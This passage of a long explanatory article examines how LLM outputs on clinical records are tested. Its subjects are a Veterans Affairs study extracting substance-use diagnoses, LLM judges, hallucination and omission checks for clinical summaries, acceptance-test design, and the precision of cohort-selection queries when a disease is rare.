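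The phrase rules couldn't catch the invented diagnoses because these contain all the right words. A simple remedy would be to skip very short notes. Another is to give the model an explicit answer for missing information, as the prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) does. It includes the answer "not_documented" and tells the model that it will need this answer many times for most notes.

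The researchers chose a threshold of 0.65 after looking at the distribution of scores, and they describe the results as stable across five thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70. Over that range, the number of alcohol extractions removed more than doubled, from 972 to 2,270, but even the higher figure is under 1% of the alcohol total, so the threshold had little effect on the size of the dataset. Testing whether it separated supported extractions from unsupported ones would require a reference standard.

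A high similarity score shows that the extracted words, or similar ones, occur in the note. Suppose a clinician writes "no evidence of alcohol use disorder" and the model copies only "alcohol use disorder". The phrase rules would not flag this, and the similarity would be 1, the maximum, because one of the windows contains exactly the copied words. The same would happen if the words came from a mention of a father's alcohol use disorder or an old entry in a problem list.

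A longer window might not help much. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) gives similarities of 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the embedding model, for "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour". Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a program meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. With a similarity threshold of 0.60, it missed all 56 changes of meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96. Frias's test sets are small, and the best embedding models distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared equally many words with the original, but no single threshold worked well.

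Exact matching is a stricter alternative. The system in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) has to quote a passage that matches the source, apart from capitals and spacing, and it records a failed extraction separately from a fact that the source doesn't mention. But exact matching rejects accurate paraphrases. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), reviewers checked 1,412 phrases that a model had taken from child welfare records, and 7.2% were accurate paraphrases. Exact matching also wouldn't detect the missing "no evidence of". Mahbub and colleagues acknowledge that grounding cannot distinguish a current diagnosis from a historical or templated one, and they left that problem to the LLM judge.

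### Comparing the extractions with the codes

Before using the judge, the team compared the filtered extractions with the codes for each visit. Agreement ranged from 75.28% for alcohol to 99.91% for inhalants. Mahbub and colleagues take this as evidence that the model identifies diagnoses reliably. But only 0.07% of the patients had an inhalant code, and high agreement, like plain accuracy on cancer stage, means little when nearly all the answers are the same. The FDA discourages reporting overall agreement alone and recommends separate figures for positive and negative results.

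A disagreement between the model and the ICD-10 codes may reveal little about the model, as the caffeine result shows. Caffeine agreement was 91.15%, so the model and the codes disagreed on nearly 9% of visits. Only 681 caffeine extractions remained after filtering, in a dataset of at least 76,549 visits, so they can account for less than one percentage point of the disagreement. The rest must be visits with a code but no extraction, probably because caffeine and amphetamine can share ICD-10 codes, as the team noted in its earlier study. If so, the model was right not to report a caffeine disorder in most of these cases.

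### What the judge and the psychologist checked

The team then gave a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, the extractions that had no matching code, which came from 80,006 notes. For each extraction, this LLM judge read the note, decided whether the extraction was correct, and supplied its own version if it marked the extraction incorrect. The study's main accuracy figure, an F1 of 0.80, comes from this step.

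The reference answers for that score came from the judge's review of the extractions. An extraction that the judge accepted became the right answer and automatically scored 1; otherwise, the judge's version became the right answer. With exact matching, every rejected extraction scores 0, so the exact-match F1 of 0.77 is the share that the judge accepted. The judge therefore rejected more than a fifth of the uncoded extractions that had passed both filters. Many of the errors were template text, patient-reported history or descriptions such as "heavy drinker" that the model had extracted as diagnoses.

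The calculation of the reported recall, also 0.80, leaves out every case in which the model returned nothing, so the figure doesn't mean that the model found 80% of the diagnoses in the notes.

A clinical psychologist reviewed a random sample of 100 of the judge's notes. On extractions without a code, the psychologist and the judge agreed in 87.67% of cases, with an AC1 of 0.80. Cohen's kappa, estimated from the published figures, would be roughly 0.65, so the two raters flagged some of the same errors and did not agree only on extractions they both accepted. The judge was slightly too lenient overall. On these 100 notes, the model's F1 was 0.82 with the judge's answers as the reference and 0.78 with the psychologist's.

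The judge was sometimes too strict about stimulants. It didn't always accept "other stimulant" as support for an amphetamine diagnosis, even when the note specified the drug elsewhere. Amphetamine's F1 score of 0.61 was one of the lowest, probably in part because of the judge's errors. The sample is too small to correct each substance's score with the methods from the worked acceptance test. For inhalants, the psychologist and the judge agreed 95% of the time, but few of the 100 notes can have contained an inhalant diagnosis.

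The larger gap is that the judge saw only positive extractions without a code. Nobody checked the extractions with a matching code or the 58% of notes in which the model found nothing. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) advise against resolving only the disagreements, which is what the RadOnc-GPT researchers did. The VA team resolved only one of the two kinds of disagreement, since it did not examine codes without an extraction.

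The model may have missed many diagnoses of alcohol use disorder, or the phrase rules may have removed them. The paper describes 144,867 patients as having both a code and an extraction for the disorder. That can't be right, because only 55.4% of the 178,467 patients, or about 98,900, had an alcohol code. The 144,867 probably includes patients with neither. If so, 7,014 patients had only an extraction and about 26,600 had only a code. Some of the patients with only a code must have had doctors who entered it without writing out the diagnosis, but others could have had diagnoses that were missed or removed.

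### Predicting who would go to specialty care

The last check, of predictive validity, didn't depend on anyone's reading of the notes. If the extracted diagnoses are real, they should help predict which patients later receive specialty care for substance use. The notes were from January 2023, and 28.9% of the patients attended a specialty clinic between February and April. The team measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who attended gets a higher risk score than one who didn't, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

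| Information used for prediction, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Codes | 0.76 |
| Extractions | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.84 |

The extractions contain useful information, since adding them to the codes raised the AUC by 0.08. Their advantage over the codes is harder to interpret because the two came in different formats. The program received each code as a yes or no, but the extractions as weighted word counts from all of a patient's notes. It could therefore use words such as "severe" and "remission", and perhaps phrasing typical of one clinic. The study doesn't mention excluding patients who were already attending a specialty clinic in January, so the wording of that clinic's notes could have helped predict their return. Reducing the extractions to a yes or no for each disorder would have made the comparison fair.

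The VA team repeated the analysis on the 7,014 patients who had an alcohol extraction but no alcohol code. Codes necessarily scored 0.50 because none of these patients had an alcohol code. The extractions scored 0.67, but since every patient had one, this score reflects differences in their wording and doesn't show that the diagnoses were correct. Of these patients, 32.2% went on to specialty care, slightly more than among all patients. This is a better sign that the diagnoses were correct, but some patients may have gone for a different problem. The team had selected only patients with at least one substance-related code in January, so those without an alcohol code had a code for something else, such as opioids.

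The same selection limits all the other results. Suppose a model finds 90% of true diagnoses and wrongly reports one for 2% of patients without the disorder. About 98% of its positive results are correct if half the patients have the disorder, but only about 70% are if 5% have it. A hospital that ran the VA system on all its patients should expect a larger share of the system's diagnoses to be false than the study found. Patients without any substance-related code would benefit most from a search of the notes, and the study included none of them.

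### When a missed diagnosis is worse than a false one

Mahbub and colleagues designed the phrase rules and the judge's task to avoid false diagnoses, even if that meant missing true ones. They reason that a missed diagnosis leaves the existing codes in place, whereas a false one adds something new to the record that other staff may act on. Szalavitz, Rigg and Wakeman (2021), in *Drug dependence is not addiction*, list stigma, the withdrawal of needed medication and even criminal consequences as possible harms. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* links stigma in hospitals to undertreated pain and to patients leaving against medical advice.

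The preference makes sense if the model writes directly to the record. For other contexts of use, the costs can be written down and compared. If p is the probability that an extraction is correct, acting on it is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false diagnosis ÷ (cost of a false diagnosis + cost of a missed one)

If a false diagnosis is four times as bad as a missed one, p has to exceed 80%. The judge accepted 77% of the uncoded extractions, so on average they would fall just short. If the output is instead a list of patients for a nurse to call about overdose prevention, and missing someone is nine times as bad as an unnecessary call, the threshold drops to 10%. Even many of the extractions that the filters removed might then be worth a call.

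Mahbub and colleagues also assume that a later clinical evaluation can make up for a missed diagnosis, which is doubtful when clinicians themselves avoid the diagnosis. *I Am Reluctant to Continue, Yet Know She Could Go into Withdrawal*, an analysis of doctors' requests for advice on opioid patients, quotes a doctor who wrote that a patient was eating the pills "like candy" but did not call it misuse. Other doctors in the analysis assumed misuse on weak evidence, so later evaluation won't reliably correct false diagnoses either.

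Research can also call for a broader definition. *Alcohol and Drug Use Disorders among Patients with Myocardial Infarction* examined whether heart attack patients with these disorders received worse care. The researchers defined the disorders as broadly as possible, partly because doctors under-record them and partly because even a past disorder can affect how staff treat someone. The VA's exclusion of "history" and "years ago" would have removed some of the patients they wanted to study.

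Because the phrase rules run after the extraction, a hospital doesn't have to apply the same preference to every use. It can keep all 622,551 extractions, mark which filter each one failed, and use different subsets for the nurse's call list and the patient record. Each subset would need its own acceptance test, with false and missed diagnoses counted separately.

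## Clinical summaries, which have no single right answer

In the Veterans Affairs study, an expert could read a note and decide whether it contained the diagnosis the model had copied out. A summary is harder to score because there is no single right version. For the invented lung cancer patient, an oncologist would want the tumour's size, the adrenal lesion and the planned pembrolizumab, while a GP might need only two lines on the diagnosis and the new drug. Both summaries could be good even if they had almost no sentences in common.

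Doctors' ratings support this. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* describes a comparison at the University of California, San Francisco, in which 22 physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a model or a doctor had written them. They found the model's summaries comparable to the doctors'.

A doctor's own text is also a poor reference for judging a summary. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages for the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1 per note. The standard was strict, though. In the first collection, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts, and a concise note can legitimately leave some facts out.

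### Why overlap scores miss a wrong dose

ROUGE, a common automatic score, counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. The table shows scores from its simplest version, the F1 score for single words, measured against this reference: "She takes 5 mg of warfarin daily. There was no sign of bleeding."

| Summary | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| "She takes 50 mg of warfarin daily. There was a sign of bleeding." | 0.85 |
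| "Warfarin continues at 5 mg each day. She has not bled." | 0.33 |

The first summary shares 11 of its 13 words with the reference, but it gives ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner and reverses the finding. The second summary is correct but shares only four words with the reference.

Embedding similarity would score the paraphrase more fairly, but Frias's tests showed that it can also miss a reversed meaning. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ROUGE and the embedding-based BERTScore correlate poorly with human ratings of medical text.

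### Doctors checking every sentence

The most direct method is to have doctors compare each sentence with the source. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to do this for 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from consultation transcripts. Two doctors checked each note for hallucinations and each transcript for omissions, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. The team graded the risk of major errors by combining their likelihood with the worst plausible harm, rated from minor upset to multiple deaths.

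| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is more likely to be major than an omission, but major omissions were still more than three times as common per note as major hallucinations (last row, calculated from their counts). This is hard to see from the published percentages because they have different denominators.

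The totals combine 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, some of which worked badly. When the model first had to list the facts in the transcript, the 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, compared with four under a structured prompt. The best configuration produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. That is encouraging, but the team had refined its prompts on the same consultations. Also, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product drafts such notes.

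GPT-4 is now an old model, but current products still make serious errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Claude Opus 5 listed possible errors in the 565 notes, and 5,898 of these errors passed a filter for importance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, with a third model to break ties. The 618 errors that survived affected 31.3% of the notes. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a connected patient record might have prevented, the share was 24.8%.

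A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. However, the physician also considered all nine rejected candidates in the sample to be real failures, so the rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. On a subset of notes, Claude Opus 5 confirmed 9.3% of candidates under the strict review instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

Differences of this kind may explain part of the variation in published hallucination rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for summarisation studies, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A pass mark such as "errors in at most 2% of summaries" means little without written rules for reviewers on what counts as an error.

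### A rating form and a judge that fills it in

Counting errors doesn't show whether a summary is useful. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced the PDSQI-9, a form on which doctors rate nine attributes of a summary. They use five-point scales to rate whether it is cited, accurate (meant to capture hallucinations), thorough (meant to capture omissions), useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and synthesised (drawing findings together). The ninth attribute is a yes/no question about stigmatising language.

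The form's reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.867, meaning that about 87% of the variation in scores came from the items rated rather than from differences between raters. An older form for doctors' notes, the PDQI-9, has been much less reliable in some settings. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes, each rated twice, in which the correlation between the ratings was 0.07.

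Doctors needed about ten minutes to score each summary, so Croxford and colleagues tested language models as judges. They used 200 summaries, each covering three to five earlier visits, and kept 40 for the final test. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in its prompt, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the scores of seven physicians. It took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary. Training a small Llama model on the doctors' scores raised its correlation from 0.332 to 0.560. A group of o3-mini judges that discussed each score reached 0.768. In one case, two of them quickly agreed on a 5 for organisation, although the doctors' median score and o3-mini's score on its own were both 3.

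The 0.818 correlation doesn't show that the judge can find dangerous errors. Its confidence interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is too narrow for 40 summaries, so the figure probably pools scores on all the attributes. A pooled correlation can be high because the doctors and the judge both give high scores for readability and low scores for synthesis, even if they disagree about which summaries are inaccurate. A summary with a tenfold dose error could also lose only a few points for accuracy and still have a good average score.

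### Checking claims one at a time

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for individual false statements. It splits a summary into short claims, such as "the patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock", and searches the patient's record for up to 50 relevant facts per claim. An LLM judge then labels each claim supported, not supported or not addressed. The judge rejected the intubation claim because nurses had recorded that doctors intubated the patient for a procedure.

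The team tested VeriFact on the records of 100 intensive care patients. Each patient had one hospital summary written by a doctor and one by a Llama model, and three clinicians labelled every statement. On the model-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' majority label on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. Two clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. Fox and colleagues report that the best configuration with newer judge models reached 93.2%. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) is the final released dataset, with 13,070 labelled statements.

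Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician, but they compare VeriFact with the clinicians' majority vote and the clinicians with each other. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so it is easier to match than a single clinician's judgements. If nearly all disagreements were two against one, the average clinician would have matched the majority on about 94% of claims and 92% of sentences. VeriFact would then be slightly worse than a clinician on claims and about equal on sentences. This calculation somewhat favours the clinicians, because their own votes count towards the majority.

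Claim checking can also fail when the text is split into claims, before the judge evaluates them. VeriFact turned one sentence about several tests into the claim that a heart ultrasound had ruled out an infection around the eye. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that models differ widely in how they split clinical notes, with Llama 3 producing fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. Any claim dropped during splitting goes unchecked. Like any check against the record, VeriFact also misses errors in the record itself.

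### Requiring a verbatim quote

Another option is to require the model that writes the summary to quote its evidence. Software can then confirm that each quote appears in the source, and a reader can compare the quote with the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models in September 2026 in *Verifiable by Construction*. The models answered 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and had to attach a verbatim quote to every claim. The researchers ran the whole test three times, and the table gives the results of each round for seven of the models.

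| Model | Claims with a matching quote (%) | Claims fully supported by the quote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1, 99.7, 97.7 | 78.3, 81.8, 79.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3, 98.2, 98.4 | 75.6, 81.3, 78.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6, 98.0, 98.3 | 72.0, 78.5, 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100, 100, 99.5 | 73.5, 69.0, 69.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0, 99.1, 98.5 | 37.1, 43.4, 43.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9, 97.8, 97.1 | 33.1, 38.9, 38.1 |
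| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5, 55.8, 59.3 | 24.9, 26.4, 26.0 |

Most models quoted text accurately, but the quote often covered only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation. The quote it gave recommended the aspirin but didn't mention 12 weeks.

Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that the model had read. When another model searched those sections for better quotes, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The low scores therefore came more from poorly chosen quotes than from invented claims. Changing the prompt to ask for a quote that supports every point of the claim raised Claude Opus 5's own score to 54.0%.

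Patient records are probably harder than guidelines. Zhang and colleagues describe their test as close to a best case, because every question had an answer in the text. In a record, an exact quote from an old note can support a claim that a newer note contradicts.

### Testing the judge

All of these automated methods rely on an LLM judge, which needs its own test against experts. The results should be reported separately for each kind of error, because high overall agreement may come mostly from correct statements. Agreement among VeriFact's clinicians was 88.5% overall but 34% on claims that at least one of them had marked as not supported. Agreement would be about that low if one clinician usually objected and the other two did not.

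Zhang and colleagues selected 70 cases by the judge's verdict: 30 it had called fully supported, 30 partly supported and 10 neither. Two of the researchers labelled the cases without seeing the verdicts. Both agreed with all 30 "fully supported" verdicts, and whenever they disagreed with the judge, it had been stricter than they were. Erring towards strictness is better than the slight leniency of the Veterans Affairs judge, but with only 30 cases checked, up to 10% of this judge's "fully supported" verdicts could still be wrong.

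Judges may also favour text from their own model family. Croxford and colleagues found no sign of this when they had GPT-4o and Mixtral judge summaries by three models, including GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated its own summaries lower than Mixtral did. Zhang and colleagues also found no such preference.

A larger problem is that some judges are stricter than others, whichever model wrote the text. In the census of AI scribes, Claude Opus 5 working alone would have flagged 27.8% of the sampled notes and GPT-5.5 would have flagged 54.8%, under the same instruction. To separate strictness from any bias toward a judge's own model family, a tester can have judges from two companies score summaries from both companies' models, then check whether each judge's scores differ more from the doctors' scores on its own family's text.

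A judge's verdicts can change between runs. Croxford and colleagues used the median of seven runs, and Zhang and colleagues used the majority of three. A hospital that runs the same judge once should expect noisier results than the published ones. The three rounds in the table can't isolate this variation, because the models wrote new answers each time. Grading the same stored summaries several times would isolate it. The judge's prompt also has to stay fixed, since adding worked examples made GPT-4o and some other judges worse, according to *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare.

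### Why hallucinations are easier to find than omissions

A model might summarise the invented lung cancer note like this: "Ex-smoker with a 6 cm adenocarcinoma of the right lower lobe, no brain metastasis, starting pembrolizumab next week." Every claim is correct and easy to support with a quote, but the summary leaves out the adrenal lesion, which may mean the cancer has spread. A checker can look up a hallucinated statement in the record, but to find an omission, the checker has to go through the whole record and decide which facts belonged in the summary. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact doesn't address omissions.

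Testers can measure this weakness with planted errors because they know exactly what is wrong. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each a sound note and a copy with one error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the rest. They then measured the fraction of pairs in which a judge scored the flawed copy lower than the sound note, where guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Rewording the prompt and taking votes didn't produce usable detection.

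The judge did better when it had specific facts to check. In the better of two versions, a single prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the sound notes. In a batch of 1,000 notes, 100 of which had an omission, it would catch 37 of the 100 and wrongly flag 56 sound notes. The other version, which checked each fact separately, flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound notes. Both versions missed omissions when the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when the examination section left out a finding that the conclusion mentioned.

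Clinical summaries are difficult to test partly because it is hard to decide which facts matter. When two leading models graded the importance of the same facts, they barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.18. With a written rubric, two models from different companies reached 0.66, though on a different set of facts.

In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, senior physicians name three facts that a good summary of each case must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Ten LLM judges then vote on whether the summary contains each fact and whether it contradicts any of them. This method suits a frozen test set because the physicians only have to choose the facts once. It can't detect when a summary omits an important fact outside those three, and it can't check summaries for new patients unless someone has listed the facts for them.

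### Whether a clinician's signature is enough

Most clinicians have far too little time to thoroughly review the notes AI scribes write, though sellers reassure buyers that a clinician reviews and signs every note. VeriFact's clinicians spent 1,618 hours on about 40,000 labels, or 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, checking a summary with 30 claims would take more than an hour.

People also tend to accept what a machine suggests. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These results show that experience protects only partly against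 this tendency. They don't measure how many errors reviewers would catch in summaries, because checking a text against a record is a different task.

Withholding doubtful outputs helps, but it can also lead to other errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians made treatment decisions with wrong AI predictions, with those predictions withheld, or without AI. Wrong predictions made their decisions less accurate. Withholding them restored some of that accuracy, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have assumed that a withheld prediction meant nothing was wrong, and a blank section in a summary could have the same effect.

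Evidence on written drafts is similar. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), residents edited hospital summaries written by a model and by physicians. The model's drafts needed less editing and ended up at least as complete and concise, but they contained more confabulations (invented statements). The study's artificial time limits may have contributed. People may be relatively better than LLM judges at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

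A hospital can measure how well clinician sign-off works by planting known errors in draft summaries on a test system and having clinicians review them with the usual time and screen layout. The test should produce a catch rate for each type of error. Until it has those rates, the hospital shouldn't assume that sign-off will correct the model's errors.

### A pass rule with two limits

An acceptance test for summaries can combine these methods. Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge summaries. The hospital randomly samples 313 patients whose records nobody used to develop the prompt. Before seeing a draft, two clinicians list the facts it must contain. They then check every claim in the draft against the record and look for each listed fact, and a third clinician settles disagreements. An error counts as harmful, as in Asgari and colleagues' study, if it could change the patient's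 diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. The system passes only if it meets both limits.

| | Limit, with 95% confidence | Summaries allowed to fail | Chance that a good system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful hallucination | below 2% | 2 of 313 | 79% at a true rate of 0.5% |
| Harmful omission | below 5% | 9 of 313 | 90% at a true rate of 2% |

The test counts summaries rather than sentences because errors in the same summary are not independent. Omissions and harmful hallucinations need separate limits, since a combined limit of 11 failures would pass a system with 11 harmful hallucinations and no omissions. Testing two limits needs no statistical correction because the system has to meet both.

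The stricter limit for hallucinations makes sense only if readers can open the record and find an omitted fact. If the summary goes to a nursing home that can't see the record, the limit for omissions should be just as strict.

Reviewers will miss some errors, which makes a system look better than it is, so the hospital should mix in extra drafts with planted errors to measure how many they miss. If reviewers catch only 80% of the planted errors, a true rate of 2% will look like 1.6%. The hospital would then need about 390 summaries to keep the same numbers of permitted failures. VeriFact or a similar checker can direct reviewers to suspicious claims, but they still have to work from their own lists to find omissions, because the best automated check in Fox and colleagues' tests missed nearly two-thirds of them.

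## Selecting patients for a study cohort

Researchers studying a treatment first have to select a cohort, the group of patients who meet the study's criteria, such as adults with type 2 diabetes who started a particular drug after 2020. A language model can do this in two ways. It can read each patient's notes and decide whether the patient meets the criteria, or it can turn the criteria into a database query, usually in SQL, with lists of codes for the diagnoses, drugs and tests. In the second case, the database selects the patients and the model never reads their records. *CohortFlow* (2026) mentions a combined approach, in which a model reads notes only for patients whose eligibility can't be determined from the structured data.

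Both methods leave room for judgement. A model that reads notes has to classify a phrase like "sugars creeping up, try metformin" as a diagnosis of diabetes or not. A query needs a starting date, a time window and a rule for how often a code must appear, but the cohort description rarely specifies all three.

### One description, nine cohorts

Experts make these choices differently too. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues asked nine research teams to rebuild the cohort of a published study of people taking GLP-1 drugs, a treatment for diabetes. All the teams received the same code lists, so they could differ only in their logic. The abstract, quoted in *Forking paths in medical research! A study with 9 research teams* (2023), reports that the teams on average matched the reference version on four of the ten inclusion criteria, and that their cohorts ranged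 from a third to ten times the size of the reference cohort. Ostropolets reports in *OHDSI Reproducibility Challenge* (2022) that all nine teams were confident they had translated the original paper's logic.

Researchers sometimes have to adapt a clinical definition because patient records lack the details it requires. The European Medicines Agency defines treatment-resistant depression as an inadequate response to at least two antidepressants, each taken at an adequate dose for long enough. Hospital databases often don't record why a patient changed drugs. In *Real‑World Clinical Characterization of Major Depressive Disorder and Treatment‑Resistant Depression*, Zeeuws, Bernagie and colleagues (2026) therefore counted anyone who started a third antidepressant or whose notes mentioned treatment resistance. Of 1,147 Belgian patients with depression, 46% met that rule. Some of them may have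 switched drugs because of side effects, and a stricter rule would exclude them. Either rule is defensible, but the broader one gives a larger estimate of the market for Johnson & Johnson, which employs two of the researchers and sells a drug for the condition.

The study team has to write out its full cohort definition before it tests a generated query, as with the breast cancer registry's 92-day limit.

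### Queries that run but select the wrong patients

Other differences are mistakes. Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, had OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 write 30 queries from published definitions of five conditions. All 30 ran after minor fixes, but one accepted a single diagnosis of an autoimmune disease when the definition required repeated diagnoses over time. Another set the threshold for a stage of kidney injury at three or more times the patient's normal creatinine, when the definition required more than three times. The first mistake could admit everyone whose doctor once suspected the disease, while the second affects only patients exactly at the threshold.

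Ye, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Richer database context improves LLM-generated EHR phenotyping algorithms*, tested eight systems on writing queries to find patients with type 2 diabetes. When the systems had little information about the database, none of their queries ran on real records from the University of North Carolina. When they had a detailed codebook, all the queries ran and found over 90% of the patients in the reference cohort. But the system that did best on synthetic records, with an F1 of 0.99, scored only 0.64 on the real ones. With recall above 90%, that F1 implies a precision of about one half, meaning that about half the patients it selected were not in the reference cohort. Some of those patients may really have had diabetes, because the reference cohort was also selected by an algorithm.

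The fact that a program runs is weak evidence that it selected the right patients. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at the Mayo Clinic in which three systems attempted 24 study protocols, twice each, on a synthetic hospital database with 1,024 tables. An adapted version of HealthFlow produced programs that ran in 41 of 48 attempts, but only one attempt gave a completely correct set of cohort outputs. In 23 attempts the program ran but returned an empty cohort, although matching patients existed. Li and colleagues' own system, which gives the model local instructions on which tables to use at each stage, was right in 44 of 48 attempts. The same team designed the benchmark around problems it knew from Mayo, so other hospitals shouldn't expect that score.

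The Mayo team also tested revisions. After they clarified one requirement, the system corrected 19 of 192 workflows but broke 11 that had been correct. A hospital that repairs a query should therefore rerun its whole frozen test set, including the cases that passed before.

### How a rare disease lowers precision

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 patients, and 1,000 of them have the disease under study. A model with a sensitivity of 95% finds 950 of them. Its specificity is 98%, so it also wrongly selects 2% of the 99,000 patients without the disease.

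| | Have the disease | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selected** | 950 | 1,980 | 2,930 |
| **Not selected** | 50 | 97,020 | 97,070 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 32% of the cohort has the disease. As with the substance use diagnoses, precision would look much higher on a test set where half the patients have it.

Even if the model found every true case, its precision in the hospital would rise only to 34%. Reaching 90% would require a specificity of about 99.9%. An easier remedy is to have the model read only the notes of patients who already have some sign of the disease, such as a related code or prescription. If this filter keeps 5,000 patients, including 950 of the true cases, the model selects about 903 true cases and 81 others. Precision rises to 92% and overall sensitivity falls to 90%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since the other patients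 who pass the filter resemble true cases and are harder to reject.

Published precision needs the same adjustment for prevalence. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* compares diagnosis codes with a model that reads notes to find eosinophilic esophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet. On the validation patients, the codes had 97% precision and 86% recall, while the model's own diagnoses had 100% precision and 75% recall. The codes had the higher F1, though the difference could be due to chance. The figures imply that about a third of these patients had the disease. If only 1% had it, the codes' precision would fall to about 30%, even with the same recall and their specificity of 98%.

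A hospital can measure precision in its own cohort by reviewing a random sample of the selected charts. Measuring recall also requires reviewing a sample of the charts the model rejected and weighting the results, as in the worked acceptance test. In *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the algorithm selects 100 patients and rejects 1,000, and reviewers read 50 charts from each group. The unweighted estimate of recall is 94%, but weighting lowers it to 62%.

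Matching patients to trials can tolerate more errors, because staff can check each suggestion before they approach the patient. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* tested three models on 85 patients and 341 patient-trial pairs. A small Mistral model found 92.2% of the eligible pairs, GPT-4.5 found 83.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 83.3%. Sensitivity alone isn't enough to rank them, since a model that accepted every pair would score 100%. The models disagreed with the human reviewers more often on longer criteria, so splitting a long criterion into parts may help.

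### How errors bias a treatment comparison

Suppose 10,000 patients take a new blood thinner and 10,000 take an old one. The new drug halves the risk of severe bleeding, with 100 cases against 200. A model reads the notes to find the cases, and the researchers divide one rate by the other to get the risk ratio. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give the formula for the rate they will observe in each group:

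observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

| Model's errors | Cases found, new drug | Cases found, old drug | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Misses 30% in both groups | 70 | 140 | 0.50 |
| Misses 5% and has 2% false alarms in both groups | 293 | 386 | 0.76 |
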